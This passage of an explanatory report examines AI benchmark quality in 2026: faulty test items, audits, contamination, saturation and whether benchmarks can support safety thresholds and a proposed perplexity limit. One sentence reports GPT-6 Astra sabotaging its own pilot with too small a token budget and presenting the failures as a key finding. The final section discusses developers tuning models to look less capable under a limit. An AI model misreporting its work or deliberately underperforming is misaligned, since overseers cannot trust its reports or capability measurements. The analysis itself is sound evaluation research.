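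These faults change how to interpret one of Epoch AI's checks. It had picked ten problems that no model had solved and given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. But if about 97 of the 125 unsolved problems were faulty, seven or eight of those ten probably were too. The launch result still holds, because faulty problems that cap scores at about 67% cannot explain scores below 2%.

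Scores on the corrected problems are now close to 100%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on version 2 of Tier 4, or about one problem missed, and describes the tier as saturated. An honest solver probably could not have scored that high on version 1, because 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems contained errors. The rise in scores since 2025 therefore reflects both better models and more accurate marking.

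### Audits of other benchmarks

Faults are common in other benchmarks too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% of them for a major issue, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was lowest for maths benchmarks (13.2%) and highest for safety and alignment benchmarks (42.2%).

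The overall rate is only a rough estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently, and 58% of its findings matched a fault on their list. Some of its other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit had already implied a ceiling of roughly 84% on SWE-bench Verified.

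Epoch AI now also audits benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced its Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026, describing them as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### Moving to unsolved problems

Correcting a benchmark's errors removes false limits on scores but doesn't make the benchmark harder. Classic reasoning benchmarks use text-only tasks that are easy to mark, that take experts a few hours, and that experts still do better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this combination is obsolete and that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features. They could use images, longer tasks or answers that need human judges, but these options take more time and money.

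In mathematics, Epoch AI chose problems that no human has solved. Its *FrontierMath* introduced the first set of these, Open Problems, in which a custom program checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI owns this benchmark outright, but OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most unsolved problems do not fit this format. A program can check whether a particular graph has a required property, but most problems ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the problems in Open Problems have no solution of the required form, so the benchmark's highest achievable score is unknown.

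FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, requires proofs instead. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from those still open. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a model must prove the statement or its negation. A separate program checks the proof. The benchmark therefore needs no answer key, although an error in translating a problem into Lean could still make the model prove the wrong statement.

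Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. Of the first five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved 2 of 68 (3%). It disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs and proved one about the prime factors of sums. In the same run it disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, but this cost $405, which was over the budget, so it did not count. Across further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

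No published proof existed for Astra to memorise, so these results are stronger evidence of what it can do than its 98% on Tier 4, part of a benchmark that OpenAI funded and can partly see. The 3% is weaker evidence of what Astra cannot do, because a model may find a proof but run out of budget while writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, with an 18-page argument that ran to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

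According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs that month. The 25% includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it is not comparable with Astra's 3%.

Once a proof is public, later models may train on it. Epoch AI's remedy is to exclude conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. At the end of October this was not yet necessary, because no model it had tested had a published cutoff later than June. Testing a model with training data up to the end of October would leave 51 conjectures. The two that Astra solved in the benchmark run would be excluded, so Astra would score zero on the remaining set.

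This filter relies on the date when a solution becomes public. A developer that finds a proof internally could train its next model on the proof before publishing it, and the filter would not remove that conjecture.

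## Whether higher scores mean real capability, and what policy can rest on them

A model can score well on a benchmark and noticeably worse on slightly altered versions of the same tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo showed this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which takes 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match, and many agents' scores fell sharply.

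Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are unlikely to be due to luck. The standard error of each drop would have been just under 7 points if each model had attempted each task once and the two sets of tasks had been unrelated. It is actually smaller, because the models made several attempts and the two sets are closely related.

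The cause is less certain. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects, so a model could not have learned them from a project's public history, as it could with SWE-bench Verified. The cause may instead be benchmark-targeted training, a leak of DeepSWE itself, or harder modified tasks. Scale AI's team had people try both GSM8K and its replica to rule out a difference in difficulty, but Qin and colleagues made no such check. Kimi also stayed ahead of DeepSeek, though its lead fell from 8.0 points to 5.5.

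### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

MaxxBench still marks answers automatically, but much office work can't be marked that way. Epoch AI has therefore tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, as Stewart reported. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

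A score of 65% still meant a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Newer models did not pass either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

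The 17-point gap probably rests on few tasks. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and the gap between two models has a standard error of about 8.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be only just significant. The lack of any passes is also partly due to the test's design. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually managed it on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do makes the test understate how much of the job they can take over.

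A different set of tasks produces a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found a similar weakness in open-ended work. Its time-horizon chart rates models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

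### Evidence that the gains are real

Models have nevertheless improved quickly at work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects.

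Memorised answers are unlikely to explain such a rise, since a freelance brief has no single correct result to reproduce. Part of the rise may come from models delivering complete, properly formed work more often. In 2025, 35.7% of the failures were incomplete or malformed deliverables. A model can stop producing these without becoming a better designer or analyst, though a client would value the change.

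The 41.3% is Anthropic's own figure, from a high-effort setting, and developers have had a year to train on similar projects. The same table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. It was hard to predict from the index that the next leading model would succeed twice as often.

Solutions to open problems are stronger evidence of capability, because there were no known answers to recall. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and the model has settled some of Erdős's conjectures. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. But a list of solved problems usually leaves out the failed attempts, so it does not show how likely a model is to solve the next one.

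Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so that a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores. This pattern is unlikely to come from training for one benchmark at a time, though it could come from training for all the popular ones at once.

Automatic checking may explain much of the conflict between the two sets of results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well in these fields because a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work. This would explain why models can prove theorems but design poor evaluations. It does not explain the rise on the Remote Labor Index, where success is hard to check automatically,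 or the drops on MaxxBench, which is scored by automatic tests.

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He believes that they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and he has studied why they drove progress anyway. The article gives the example of ImageNet, an image classification benchmark on which a neural network's win in 2012 set off the rise of deep learning.

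A developer choosing between two methods only needs a benchmark to rank the better one first. ImageNet could do that without measuring vision in general, and Xiao and Cheng's finding that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards suggests that today's benchmarks often can too. A regulator needs to know whether the best model is dangerous, which a ranking doesn't show.

### False alarms and false reassurance

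Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A model that would get 60% on unseen items has trained on half the test and answers that half perfectly. Its score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, so the developer adds safeguards that the model's actual knowledge does not yet warrant. Contamination mainly threatens claims that a model has a capability. It does little harm to claims that a model lacks one, because a low score is stronger evidence of inability when the model has trained on some of the answers.

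Faulty items can instead keep a dangerous model below the threshold. The audit by Wang and colleagues flagged 42.2% of tasks in safety and alignment benchmarks. Even if only half of those flags are right, a perfect solver would average about 79%, just short of the 80% that triggers the safeguards.

SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, shows how hard a score is to interpret when both problems may be present. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Scores on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no honest solution could pass a broken task, the highest honest score was about 70%, and reaching 80.3% required recall or lucky guesses. Some of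 the faults may instead have let wrong solutions pass. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that lists the results of manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A regulator could then see whether a score was close to the test's real ceiling. An audit trail would not help with saturation, because even a sound test produces no low scores once every model passes it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and describes this as the limit of what the test can measure. That result can support a claim that Astra has the skills tested, but the test can no longer help anyone argue that Astra lacks a dangerous skill.

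### Whether a fixed benchmark can still rule out danger

Anthropic ran into this problem in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. One danger threshold in its safety framework is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of their scoring range. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, reported in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies it). They said the model could not do the job. They judged from experience of the actual work, which no benchmark fully covers, but outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own employees.

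Soon afterwards, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity argued that the problem would become general. If progress continues at the current rate, the researcher expects that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Opus 4.6 had already completed more than 80% of METR's own tasks. Its estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% interval was 60 hours because so few tasks remained unsolved.

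Harder tasks are expensive because METR has to pay experts to complete them to measure how long they take. Two such human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. The researcher estimates that this could easily cost more than a million dollars, or over $300 an hour. At $100 an hour, wages would total $320,000. A large developer or a government could afford either sum.

Time is the more serious constraint. Newsroom America reports that the original METR chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would pass 32 hours in less than six months, possibly before the new tasks are ready. After about 16 months, in mid-2027, it would reach 12 × 2⁴ = 192 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Two baselines for each of 50 tasks of that length would take 19,200 hours and cost about $6 million at the researcher's implied rate.

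Some benchmarks from 2026 are still far from saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, but failing to prove a conjecture is poor evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. Epoch AI's work tasks are more relevant to the threshold in Anthropic's framework, because a model that cannot run a pilot experiment properly is unlikely to replace a researcher. Yet the best average score on these tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports. The forecast is therefore convincing for skills that a program can check, such as exploiting software flaws, and less certain for open-ended work that people have to grade. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot establish an upper bound on capability, benchmarks could never rule these dangers out, and saturation removes only supporting evidence.

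The alternatives have weaknesses too. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without AI, but one on biological weapons took months, and developers may have released stronger models by then. Companies can also give outside assessors access to internal information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example. According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

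Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also reported that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

Governments also draw on benchmark evidence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the time-horizon chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. The chart's long-run trend reasonably supports the claim that capabilities are growing fast, because it draws on many models. Its estimate for the newest model is much weaker evidence. If a law had imposed new duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, METR's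 results could not have shown whether the law applied to Opus 4.6.

The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among its indicators of systemic risk. It uses high scores to identify powerful models, so saturation matters less, but contamination could lead regulators to classify a model as more capable than it is.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text and requires no questions or answer keys.

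For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it raises that probability to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2, which is better. Any unpublished text can serve as the test, and a long one gives a precise result. Perplexity also has no obvious saturation point. Real text is never fully predictable, so there is a lowest achievable value, but nobody knows what it is.

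Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

Under a limit, developers would gain by making their models look less capable, which reverses the usual incentive. They could train a model to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its useful skills, or leave the base model's perplexity alone and add capability through reinforcement learning, better scaffolds or larger token budgets. Contamination would also put the developer at a disadvantage, because leaked text lowers a model's perplexity and brings it closer to the limit. Keeping the text private would prevent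 that false alarm, but a developer could still build a much more capable model whose perplexity stayed within the limit.
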